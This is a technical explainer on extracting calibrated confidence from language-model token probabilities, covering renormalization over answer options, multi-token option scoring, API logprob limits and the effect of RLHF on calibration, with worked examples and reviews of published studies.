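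*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* measured the difference by computing ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, with 500 examples in each.

| Prompt | Average change in ECE | Share of combinations that moved by more than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the question | 0.085 | 4% |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 16% |
| Plain request for the answer | 0.135 | 24% |
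| Changed output format or reasoning request | 0.173 | 24% |
| Three worked examples | 0.247 | 52% |
| All combinations | 0.149 | 24% |

The median change was 0.065, so a minority of bad cases raises the average. The worst was Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentiment task with a changed output format, where normalizing alone took the ECE from 0.891, which is very poorly calibrated, to 0.066, which is very well calibrated. The changes in the table are absolute values, so they don't show whether normalizing helped every time. The paper's advice is to state whether an ECE is raw or normalized, and to prefer the normalized one when comparing results across papers or across tasks with different numbers of options.

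### The charge that renormalizing causes overconfidence

Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) take the opposite view in *The Silent Vote*. They call the distortion from discarding synonyms of the labels "renormalization bias". In their example, a model would describe a text as thrilling but has to choose between Joy and Sadness, so the probability on "thrilling" is discarded before confidence is computed. Holtzman and colleagues had worried that such losses lead to the wrong answer. Badhe and colleagues argue that the losses also make the remaining distribution too peaked, so the classifier looks more confident than it should.

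The error formula supports only part of this. Renormalizing overstates the top option when that option's share of the leaked probability is smaller than its share of the visible probability, and understates it when the share is larger. In the "thrilling" example, the word belongs with Joy, so if Joy was already ahead, recovering the lost probability would make the classifier more confident. Discarding synonyms can therefore cause overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how the leaked probability splits among the options.

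Their remedy, semantic softmax, estimates that split from the model's own vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, its output embedding, and uses it to compute the token's logit. Tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, which cosine similarity measures on a scale that reaches 1 for identical directions. The method takes the $K$ most probable tokens without any restriction and gives each token $v$ a weight for each label $\ell$:

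$$w(v,\ell) = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(E_v, E_\ell) - \tau\bigr)$$

The threshold $\tau$ filters out loosely related tokens. The credence in a label is its share of the weighted probability:

$$P_{\text{sem}}(\ell) = \frac{\sum_v P(v)\,w(v,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \sum_v P(v)\,w(v,\ell')}$$

In an invented example, a model gives probability 0.10 to Joy, 0.05 to Sadness and 0.20 to "thrilled". Plain renormalization ignores "thrilled" and gives Joy 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. With $\tau$ at 0.8, as in the main experiments, each label has similarity 1 to itself and so a weight of 0.2. If "thrilled" has similarity 0.9 to Joy and below 0.8 to Sadness, it counts toward Joy with a weight of 0.1 and does not count toward Sadness. Joy then rises to 0.04/0.05, or 0.80.

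Now suppose "thrilled" also has similarity 0.88 to Sadness, because both are words for feelings. It then adds probability to both labels, and Joy drops to 0.61. The same token can therefore make the credence sharper or flatter, depending on which labels it is similar to. If two labels have a similarity above 0.8 to each other, the formula moves probability between them even when none has leaked.

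Badhe and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini. They used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments sorted into 28 emotions, and an ambiguous part of Civil Comments, where annotators disagreed about toxicity. The table shows results for ordinary constrained decoding first, then semantic softmax. Macro-F1 is computed from the chosen labels and gives every label equal weight.

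| Model and data | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B, GoEmotions | 0.574 → 0.069 | 0.842 → 0.591 | 0.712 → 0.763 | 0.229 → 0.267 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Civil Comments | 0.482 → 0.108 | 0.571 → 0.517 | 0.784 → 0.882 | 0.412 → 0.451 |
| Phi-4-mini, Civil Comments | 0.395 → 0.092 | 0.542 → 0.498 | 0.812 → 0.835 | 0.421 → 0.451 |

Phi-4-mini on GoEmotions ended with an ECE of 0.065, and its AUROC crept from 0.744 to 0.756.

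### Recovered votes or plain smoothing?

The large drop in ECE, from 0.574 to 0.069, may not come from using synonyms. The baseline was very overconfident, and anything that pulls an overconfident classifier's scores towards the middle will lower its ECE. Temperature scaling does this without synonyms, by dividing all log-odds by one fitted number. The table has no temperature-scaled baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the synonyms. Semantic softmax also needed tuning. Badhe and colleagues recommend $\tau = 0.8$ because it gave the lowest ECE, and finding that value takes labelled examples, which could also have been used to fit a temperature.

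Some of the gain looks like recovered information. Rescaling by a temperature never changes which label is most probable, so it couldn't have raised macro-F1. With two labels, it also leaves the ranking of items unchanged, so it couldn't have raised AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.784 to 0.882, assuming the task's only labels were toxic and not toxic.

Other figures point towards smoothing. If Civil Comments is a two-label task, predicting 50/50 for every comment gives a Brier score of 0.50 at worst, slightly better than Qwen's 0.517 with semantic softmax. Badhe and colleagues also list 20 comments with their scores before and after. In 18, the score moved closer to 0.5. But two of those 18 crossed 0.5 and the other two comments moved further away from it, and a temperature above 1 can't do either.

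The strongest evidence is a threshold sweep in the paper's appendix. Raising the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95 should leave little except the labels, which makes the method close to ordinary renormalization.

| Tokens considered ($K$) | ECE at $\tau$ = 0.80 | ECE at $\tau$ = 0.95 | Macro-F1 at $\tau$ = 0.80 | Macro-F1 at $\tau$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (main experiments) | 0.115 | 0.184 | 0.433 | 0.436 |
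| 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.199 | 0.432 | 0.389 |

Including the neighbours improved calibration with both 50 and 1,000 tokens, but it improved the choice of label only with 1,000. Judging by the macro-F1 scores, the sweep appears to use Civil Comments. Yet its ECE without neighbours is already under 0.20, far below the 0.395 and 0.482 for ordinary decoding on that dataset. Either the sweep used a different sample or much of the headline gain has little to do with synonyms.

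Semantic softmax probably recovers some probability mass that belongs to the answer options, but smoothing could account for a good part of the drop in ECE. Comparing it with a temperature fitted on the same data would settle this easily. The method is untested on larger models, and Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that adding neighbours could bring in noise where a model's embeddings cluster poorly.

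The gain, whatever its source, would not help with the moderator's leak, because her model's probability went to openings such as "This". The embedding of "This" does not show whether the sentence will end in yes or no.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Müller and colleagues compared $q_i$ with the raw $p_i$, while Badhe and colleagues compared it with an estimate of $c_i$. For Yes on the moderator's message, $q_i$ is 0.25, $p_i$ is 0.10 and $c_i$ is 0.60, so renormalizing brings her estimate closer to $c_i$ but leaves it far too low.

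The tasks differed as well. Müller and colleagues used exam questions with the letters A to D as options. A letter has few synonyms, so most of the leaked probability reflects formatting, and dropping it is sensible. Emotion words overlap heavily in meaning with words outside the list, so the probability that leaks to those words is much more likely to be evidence about the answer. An evaluator's choice between letters and words as options therefore partly determines which kind of leak occurs.

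### Other ways to treat the leak

Each rule for handling leaked mass amounts to a value for $r_i$. On the moderator's message they give the following.

| Treatment | Assumption about the leaked 0.60 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | It settles on no option | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Renormalization | It splits like the visible mass | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Equal split | Half goes to each option | 0.40 | 0.60 |
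| Following replies to the end | The supposed true split, 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interval | None | 0.10–0.70 | 0.30–0.90 |

With two options, splitting the leaked mass equally puts the estimate in the middle of the interval, so for the moderator it can't be wrong by more than 0.30, whereas renormalization could be wrong by 0.45. But an equal split treats a leak caused by format as if it were ignorance. If a base model puts a total of 0.24 on four letters, an equal split caps the top letter at 0.43, however well the model knows the answer.

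*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses an equal split only for options too improbable for the software to report. It divides the unreported probability equally among them, caps each share at the probability of the least likely reported option, and then renormalizes. This is reasonable when the unreported probability is small, but it still ignores the probability on reported tokens that aren't answer options.

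An explicit "other" category lets a model express the judgment that no option fits. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for mathematics problems with instructions to list fewer than five candidate answers, always including "None of the above", and to give confidences that sum to 1. This works well there because the right answer may be missing from the list. But a message either breaks the rules or doesn't. If the moderator adds "Can't tell", any probability assigned to it is an abstention, and she still has to decide what to do with the message. The extra option also does nothing about replies that open with "This". She shouldn't relabel the leaked 0.60 as credence in "other", since most of those replies do reach a verdict.

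Another approach is to exclude cases where too much probability is missing. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probability of the valid answers in each experimental condition, flags any condition where the total is below 0.90, and excludes it from analyses that need the whole distribution. In the remaining conditions, the interval is at most 0.10 wide, so renormalizing can't be off by more than 0.10. But because the software returns only the five most probable tokens, a condition may be flagged when the model spreads its probability over many valid answers. The exclusions can therefore remove the cases where the model was least certain.

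The easiest improvement is to report the option mass beside the credence. From "Yes 0.25, option mass 0.40", a reader can recover the raw 0.10 and the interval from 0.10 to 0.70, whereas "Yes 0.25" alone could equally come from a model with no leak. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, 11 models read clinical interviews and rated eight symptoms. The study renormalized the probabilities of the permitted ratings and kept their original total as a measure of how well each model followed the format.

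Median option mass ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across the models and poorly predicted their quality. The table gives each model's median AUROC for ranking people who screened positive for depression on a questionnaire above those who did not.

| Model | Option mass | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1.00 | 0.63 |
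| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Phi-3.5 mini followed the format almost perfectly but ranked people only a little better than chance, while gpt-oss leaked about a tenth of its probability and ranked them well. Low option mass is a reason to distrust the renormalized number, but the number can still be wrong for reasons other than leakage when option mass is high.

Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had practically no leak and ranked people about equally well. In their typical set-ups, Qwen would flag 24 of every 100 people for depression and Mistral would flag 80, when about 30 had screened positive. Because $L$ is near zero for both models, the error formula gives a renormalizing error near zero, so the disagreement must come from the probabilities themselves.

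## How are options scored when they are several tokens long or hidden by the API?

The moderator's options, Yes and No, are single tokens, so dividing by the option mass gives her one answer. With longer options, this calculation is ambiguous. Suppose the question is which city a message refers to, and the options are New York and Boston. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "Boston" 0.3. After "New", it gives "York" 0.2 and splits the other 0.8 among "Orleans", "Jersey", "Delhi" and other continuations. An evaluator can renormalize over the two cities in at least three ways.

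- Whole-string scoring multiplies the probabilities of an option's tokens. New York gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and Boston gets 0.30, so New York's share is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.
- Stepwise masking, the usual form of constrained decoding, renormalizes over the permitted tokens at each position. "New" gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. "York" is then the only token allowed, so New York keeps 0.625.
- Length-normalized scoring takes the geometric mean of an option's token probabilities. New York scores √0.10 = 0.316 and Boston 0.30, so New York's share is 0.51.

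The model's output is the same in all three cases, but Boston scores highest under whole-string scoring and New York scores highest under the other two rules.

### Masking is not conditioning

Suppose a model freely writes 100 replies to a question whose valid answers are New York and Boston. Fifty replies begin with "New", 10 of those continue with "York", and another 30 say "Boston". Discarding the invalid replies leaves 40, of which 10 say New York. This is conditioning on a valid answer, and whole-string scoring computes the resulting probability directly. Masking instead turns the 40 replies that would have named New Orleans or New Jersey into "New York", giving it 50 replies out of 80.

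What masking ignores is how likely each prefix is to finish as a valid answer. Let $h(u)$ be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the partial reply $u$, ends on one of the options. Exact conditioning chooses the next token $v$ with probability

$$P(v \mid u, \text{valid}) = \frac{P(v \mid u)\,h(uv)}{\sum_w P(w \mid u)\,h(uw)}$$

After "New", $h$ is 0.2. After "Boston", it is 1 if the reply stops there. The weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so New York again gets 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Masking sets $h$ to 1 for every token that could still lead to an option, however unlikely that is.

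Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use a toy model that writes five random binary digits to show how large the gap between conditioning and masking can get. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 are equally likely, so conditioning gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and masking then forces the other four to be 0.

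Ordinary moderation labels can cause the same problem. Suppose the options are "harmful" and "not harmful", and the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.3 and "not" a probability of 0.5, with "harmful" following "not" a fifth of the time. Masking then gives 0.625 for "not harmful", most of which comes from replies such as "not sure" or "not enough context". Whole-string scoring gives 0.25. Counting many constrained samples doesn't help, because the proportion converges on 0.625. Reading only the first token also gives 0.625, and it fails completely when labels share that token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "very positive" and "very negative".

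Exact conditioning takes little compute when the list of options is short. The software appends each option to the prompt, reads the probabilities of its tokens in one short pass through the network, multiplies them, and divides by the total over the list. But the grammar of a database query language allows too many valid strings to sum over, so computing $h$ exactly is intractable. Özgü and colleagues approximate it by letting the model write 1,000 unconstrained replies per grammar and training a small classifier to predict, from each partial reply, whether the finished text will be valid. Averaged across grammars, their best versions diverged from the exact distribution between a fifth and a quarter as much as masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

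An option's score should also include the probability that the reply stops there, since "Boston" might continue as "Boston Celtics". *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives an example where stopping greatly affects the result. The valid answers are "a" and "ba". The model writes "a" first with probability 0.6 and then stops with probability 0.1, so "a" has a total probability of 0.06. It writes "b" first with probability 0.4, follows it with "a" with probability 0.01, and then always stops, so "ba" has a total probability of 0.004. Conditioning on the valid answers gives "ba" a probability of 0.004/0.064, or 0.0625, whereas masking gives it 0.4.

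### Corrections for length and wording

Every extra token multiplies a string's probability by a number below 1, so whole-string scoring tends to favour short options. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense had Llama 3.1 8B sort questions from Yahoo into topics, it heavily over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports". The penalty on longer labels correctly reflects what the model would write, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence about which topic fits.

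*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compares four scores for an answer $a$ after a question $q$. The last column applies each score to the two cities, exponentiating each city's score and dividing by the sum of the two exponentials.

| Normalization | Score | What it corrects | New York's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ | Nothing | 0.25 |
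| Token | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ ÷ number of tokens | The penalty for extra tokens | 0.51 |
| Character | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ ÷ number of characters | The same penalty, measured without the tokenizer | 0.48 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\ln \dfrac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$ | Wording that is rare or common whatever the question | 0.14 |

The character counts include the leading space, as *OLMES* prescribes. The PMI row uses hypothetical probabilities of 0.02 for New York and 0.01 for Boston after a bare "Answer:".

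Byte normalization divides by the number of bytes needed to store the string. It is identical to character normalization for plain English, but the two scores diverge when options mix scripts, because the common UTF-8 encoding uses two bytes for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters.

None of these corrections gives the probability that an answer is true. The geometric mean measures how predictable a string is per token, and earlier tokens often make later ones predictable. After "Business &", for example, "Finance" is nearly certain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that length normalization led Llama to over-predict the label "Business & Finance".

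Dividing by length also flattens the distribution, even when all options are equally long. If every option has $n$ tokens, token normalization is equivalent to setting the temperature to $n$. Two five-token options with shares of 0.90 and 0.10 become about 0.61 and 0.39. Character normalization also flattens the distribution over single-token options. Counting the leading space, "Yes" has four characters and "No" has three, and normalizing by these lengths raises the moderator's credence in Yes from 0.25 to 0.46. Gu and colleagues noticed a mild form of this effect on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where some models scored slightly better with character normalization only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

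PMI, the correction Holtzman and colleagues proposed, gives ratios of 5 and 30 for the two cities. Dividing each ratio by their total gives shares that sum to 1, but these shares leave out the model's prior preference for one answer, some of which may be knowledge worth keeping.

Gu and colleagues chose among the scores by comparing their accuracy on 15 base models. PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, where the right answer often has unusual wording, and character normalization was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. These results support using the scores to rank options, but accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, so they offer no evidence that the resulting shares are calibrated.

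Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine two of the corrections by dividing the geometric mean by the label's average score on inputs without content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. With five worked examples, this beat the next-best method by an average of 7.6 points of macro-F1 across four models and eight datasets. It helped most when there were many long labels. When the labels were four short news topics, the correction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 83.8 to 78.0.

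### Conditional and unconditional answer probability

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compare a raw string probability with a share among the options as measures of a base model's progress. The unconditional answer probability is the correct option's own score, and the conditional answer probability is its share of the options' total. If New York is right, these are 0.10 and 0.25. Qian and colleagues point out that both are true model probabilities only when the evaluator applies no length or PMI normalization.

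If further training raised the option mass from 0.10 to 0.40 and the options kept their 1:3 split, New York's unconditional probability would quadruple while its conditional probability stayed at 0.25.

That sensitivity is useful during training. Qian and colleagues scored checkpoints of 26 small models, each trained in one of four languages. They judged each scoring method by whether its scores rose steadily with training, were clearly distinguishable from chance, and ranked the models consistently. Unconditional answer probability won 93% of its pairwise comparisons with other metrics. On three larger models, its win rate fell to 63%, while plain accuracy's rose from 6% to 37%. The study could include conditional probability only for Norwegian, so the evidence against it is limited.

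For a credence, the preference should be reversed. A score that rises because the model has learned to phrase its answers is useful for tracking progress, but the moderator doesn't want her estimate of harm to depend on phrasing. Qian and colleagues' criteria don't include calibration.

### Letters instead of answer texts

Listing the options under letters and scoring only the letters removes the length problem if the model can handle the format. Llama3-70B got 93.7% of ARC-Challenge right when Gu and colleagues scored letters and 69.0% when they scored each answer's text. The eight weakest of their 15 models were close to chance with letters and did better with answer text. One of the stronger models, OLMo-7B-0424, began to handle lettered questions only after about 400 billion tokens of training.

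Qian and colleagues also tested a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores the text of each one. The prompt then contains the exact wording being scored, which should reduce competition from synonyms, but you again have to choose between whole-string and length-normalized scoring. For a current chat model, letters or other single-token labels are simpler.

### Several tokens for one option

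Even a single-token label can have variants, such as "Yes" and "yes". Suppose the moderator's 0.10 on Yes is split into 0.06 on "Yes" and 0.04 on "yes", while all 0.30 on No is on the token "No". If she reads only the capitalized forms, she gets 0.06/0.36, or 0.17, instead of 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Taking the larger variant gives the same wrong result. Adding the two probabilities is valid because a reply can begin with only one of these tokens. Adding their logits or log-probabilities does not give the combined probability.

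If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the model is left to produce the space before the letter, usually as part of the letter's token. If the prompt already includes the space, the evaluator has to read the probability of the bare letter instead. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on MMLU. All 15 models were more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, and 12 had lower ECE. The table shows four of the 15 models, with the bare-letter results first.

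| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% → 63.9% | 0.026 → 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% → 58.0% | 0.074 → 0.017 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% → 83.2% | 0.011 → 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% → 82.6% | 0.039 → 0.049 |

The change moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, Qwen gained more than 11 points. With numbered options, the two conventions gave identical results for Llama 3.1 8B because its tokenizer always separates the space from a digit.

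These figures don't measure the benefit of adding up variants. The two conventions end the prompt differently, so their probabilities belong to different distributions and the evaluator can't add them. She should choose one prompt, preferably without a trailing space, and add up the probabilities of every variant that can follow it.

### When the API returns only the top 20 tokens

Commercial APIs often return probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. An option missing from the list still has some probability, but it can't exceed the probability of the 20th token, $p_{\min}$, or the total unreported probability, $r$.

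*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' survey answers with those of the American public, gave a missing option the smaller of these two values, an upper bound on its true probability. The equal-split rule in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) has a looser cap, since the least likely returned option can be far more probable than the 20th token.

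Suppose the API returns A at 0.70, B at 0.15 and C at 0.04, plus 17 other tokens that total 0.08, the smallest of them at 0.001. D is not among the returned tokens, and the unreported probability is 0.03. The 2023 rule assigns D a probability of 0.001 before renormalizing, and the 2026 rule assigns it 0.03.

The evaluator can bound the damage without choosing a rule. Let $V$ be the total probability of the returned options and $k$ the number of missing ones. Together the missing options hold at most $B = \min(r,\ k\,p_{\min})$, so the renormalized credence $q_i$ in a returned option with probability $p_i$ satisfies

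$$\frac{p_i}{V+B} \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{V}$$

In the example, A's credence must lie between 0.786 and 0.787. The 2026 rule gives 0.761, which is impossible but not far off.

The error grows when the options hold little of the probability. Suppose "No" has probability 0.02, "Yes" is missing, the 20th token has 0.01, and 0.30 is unreported. The credence in Yes can then be anything from 0 to 0.33. The 2023 rule gives 0.33. The 2026 rule assigns Yes the same 0.02 as No and gives 0.50, even though Yes must be less likely than No. The 2026 rule is better in one respect when several options are missing, because its equal split never assigns them more than the unreported total, as the 2023 rule can. Capping the equal split at $p_{\min}$ would fix both faults.

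If the software returns none of the options, the 2026 rule assigns them equal probabilities. The rule would give each letter 0.25 on every question for gemma-3-27b-pt, the base model that never had a letter among its top 20 tokens in Müller and colleagues' tests. A reader would conclude that the model had no opinion, when the software had returned no information about the letters. Marking such items as missing would be better.

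Spelling variants also loosen the bound. If the evaluator recognizes three spellings of D, each could have a probability just below the cutoff, so the upper bound on D's total probability is $3p_{\min}$ or $r$, whichever is smaller.

### Which models return token probabilities

Evaluators can read every logit when a model's weights are public, but many APIs for hosted models withhold the log-probabilities that standard benchmarks need, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

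Support for log-probabilities varies by model and interface. As of August 2026, the reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warned that the accepted parameters can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, includes a user's working request for the top 20 tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. On Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error with Gemini 2.0 Flash in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and the reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. That exchange is old and doesn't show what Google's own interface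 offers now.

Forum posts are weak evidence and access can change without notice, so an evaluator should send a test request to the exact model she plans to use and record the date. If the request fails, she can't measure the option mass or the leak. As Biderman and colleagues point out, she then has to work from generated text, where prompt formatting and answer extraction add variance.

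## What does RLHF do to token probabilities?

Even an evaluator who can read every logit needs to know whether the resulting probabilities are well calibrated, which depends on how the developer trained the model. Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. RLHF and similar training tend to make models overconfident, even as they reduce the probability mass that leaks outside the answer options.

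### Why predicting text favours calibration

During pretraining, the loss on each piece of text is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what came next. Suppose that on a large group of two-answer questions, a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is $-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$. Giving the same answers 0.6 would lower the loss to 0.673. This requires no new facts, only lowering the probability to 0.6 whenever it would have been 0.7. Because the adjustment is so simple, training that keeps reducing the loss should produce it.

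Nakkiran and colleagues built this idea into a theory that covers whole replies as well as single tokens. It has four parts.

1. A collapsing function $B$ sorts every possible reply into an answer class. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all go into one class. The probability of a class is the total probability of the replies in it, $\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$.
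2. The model's confidence $c$ is the probability of its most probable class. The model is calibrated over the classes if, among questions with confidence $c$, the top class is right a share $c$ of the time.
3. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply in the top class by $e^t$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The number $t$ may depend on $c$ but on nothing else about the question.
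4. The model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss.

Their theorem is that calibration over the classes and this local optimality are the same property. A short calculation shows why. On questions with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, an adjustment of size $t$ changes the expected loss by

$$\Delta(t) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^t) - a\,t$$

The slope of this curve at $t = 0$ is $c - a$, so a small negative $t$ lowers the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive $t$ lowers it when confidence is below accuracy. When $c = a$, no change in $t$ lowers the loss. In the example above, the best $t$ is −0.44, which multiplies the top class's probability by 0.64 before rescaling. This lowers the confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 and reduces the loss by 0.023.

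Applying the theorem to real models takes two more steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues could prove only weaker versions of both. The first is to assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused. The second is to establish which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make every "Paris" reply less likely, it has to estimate, from the first token on, how likely the reply is to give Paris as the answer. This is trivial when the reply is a single letter, because the first token is the answer, but the model usually can't do it at the start of a reply that works through a page of algebra before answering.

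If the moderator's model were a base model, the theory would apply to the 0.60 for Yes and 0.40 for No that she would get by following every reply to its end, but not necessarily to the renormalized 0.25 and 0.75, which leave out most of the replies.

The theory's guarantee is also weaker than a moderator might hope, because it pools all answers that have the same confidence. Suppose a model has confidence 0.7 on 200 messages. It calls 100 of them harmful and is right about 50, and it calls the other 100 harmless and is right about 90. It counts as calibrated because it is right 70% of the time overall, but half of the messages it flags for removal are harmless.

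### Where calibration held and where it broke

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or when a model reasons before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of these predictions on open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt included five worked examples, written as short answers, full sentences or, for maths only, step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). For each question, they sampled 50 replies from a model at temperature 1. They then grouped the replies by meaning, using text matching or a second language model, and took the largest group's share of the replies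 as the model's confidence.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the tests, including models with under a billion parameters. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy, so a weak base model can be as well calibrated as a strong one. Whether they answered in a word or in a sentence made no difference to their calibration.

Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies, so it still trains on prediction loss. DPO raises the probability of replies that people preferred relative to those they rejected. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the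 other two were better calibrated. Because the three models share the same starting weights and differ by known training stages, this is close to a controlled test, though it covers only one base model.

Even base models that were calibrated on maths problems when answering immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 replies was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality, so confidence was far below accuracy. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

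Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small add-on, trained to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted badly, mostly in the reasoning condition, the original model was badly calibrated. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an evaluator could in principle run it before labelling anything. The evidence for it comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style on GSM8K.

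### Why reward training need not preserve calibration

A model minimizes prediction loss by matching the true frequencies, but it maximizes expected reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring reply. If answer A is right 70% of the time, answer B is right the other 30%, and each right answer earns a reward of 1, a calibrated model that answers A with probability 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while a model that always answers A earns 0.70.

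Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Training then aims for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$, the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

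$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This adjustment has the same form as the one in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. In pretraining, the gap between confidence and accuracy determines the adjustment's size, so the adjustment stops once the two agree. In RLHF, the reward determines the size, regardless of whether confidence and accuracy agree.

With two answers, the effect is easiest to see in log-odds:

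$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, each answer's reward equals its chance of being right, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward difference of 0.4, divided by $\beta$, adds 4 to the log-odds of A, raising them from 0.85 to 4.85. The probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.99, though training has added no information about the question and A is still right 70% of the time.

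The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, with a strong and a weak penalty.

| Base probability of A (also its chance of being right) | After training, $\beta$ = 1 | After training, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 |

Within each column the order survives, so an evaluator with labelled examples could still work out how often answers with a given score are correct. This depends on the reward favouring correct answers. Suppose raters prefer B's tone, so B earns 0.4 more reward than A. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-odds of A fall from 0.85 to −3.15 and its probability drops to 0.04. If such bonuses vary from question to question, the scores no longer rank answers by their chance of being right, and no fixed mapping can restore the order.

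RLHF can exaggerate human preferences in the same way. Developers often fit the reward so that the difference in reward between two replies equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer a reply, its reward is 0.41 higher. A model that starts from even odds and is trained with $\beta$ at 0.1 will then write that reply 98% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this excess "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model favours one letter whether or not it is right. Before recalibration, the aligned models they studied had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.14 and 0.20.

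Only measurement can show how much of this sharpening carries over to the letters A to D. The formula describes the end point of ideal training on the replies that earn the reward, but actual training stops earlier, and developers mostly reward full conversational replies.

### The first measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options under letters, the largest models' letter probabilities were well calibrated across many sets of questions, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not guarantee calibration on TruthfulQA, because it assumes that the questions resemble the training text.

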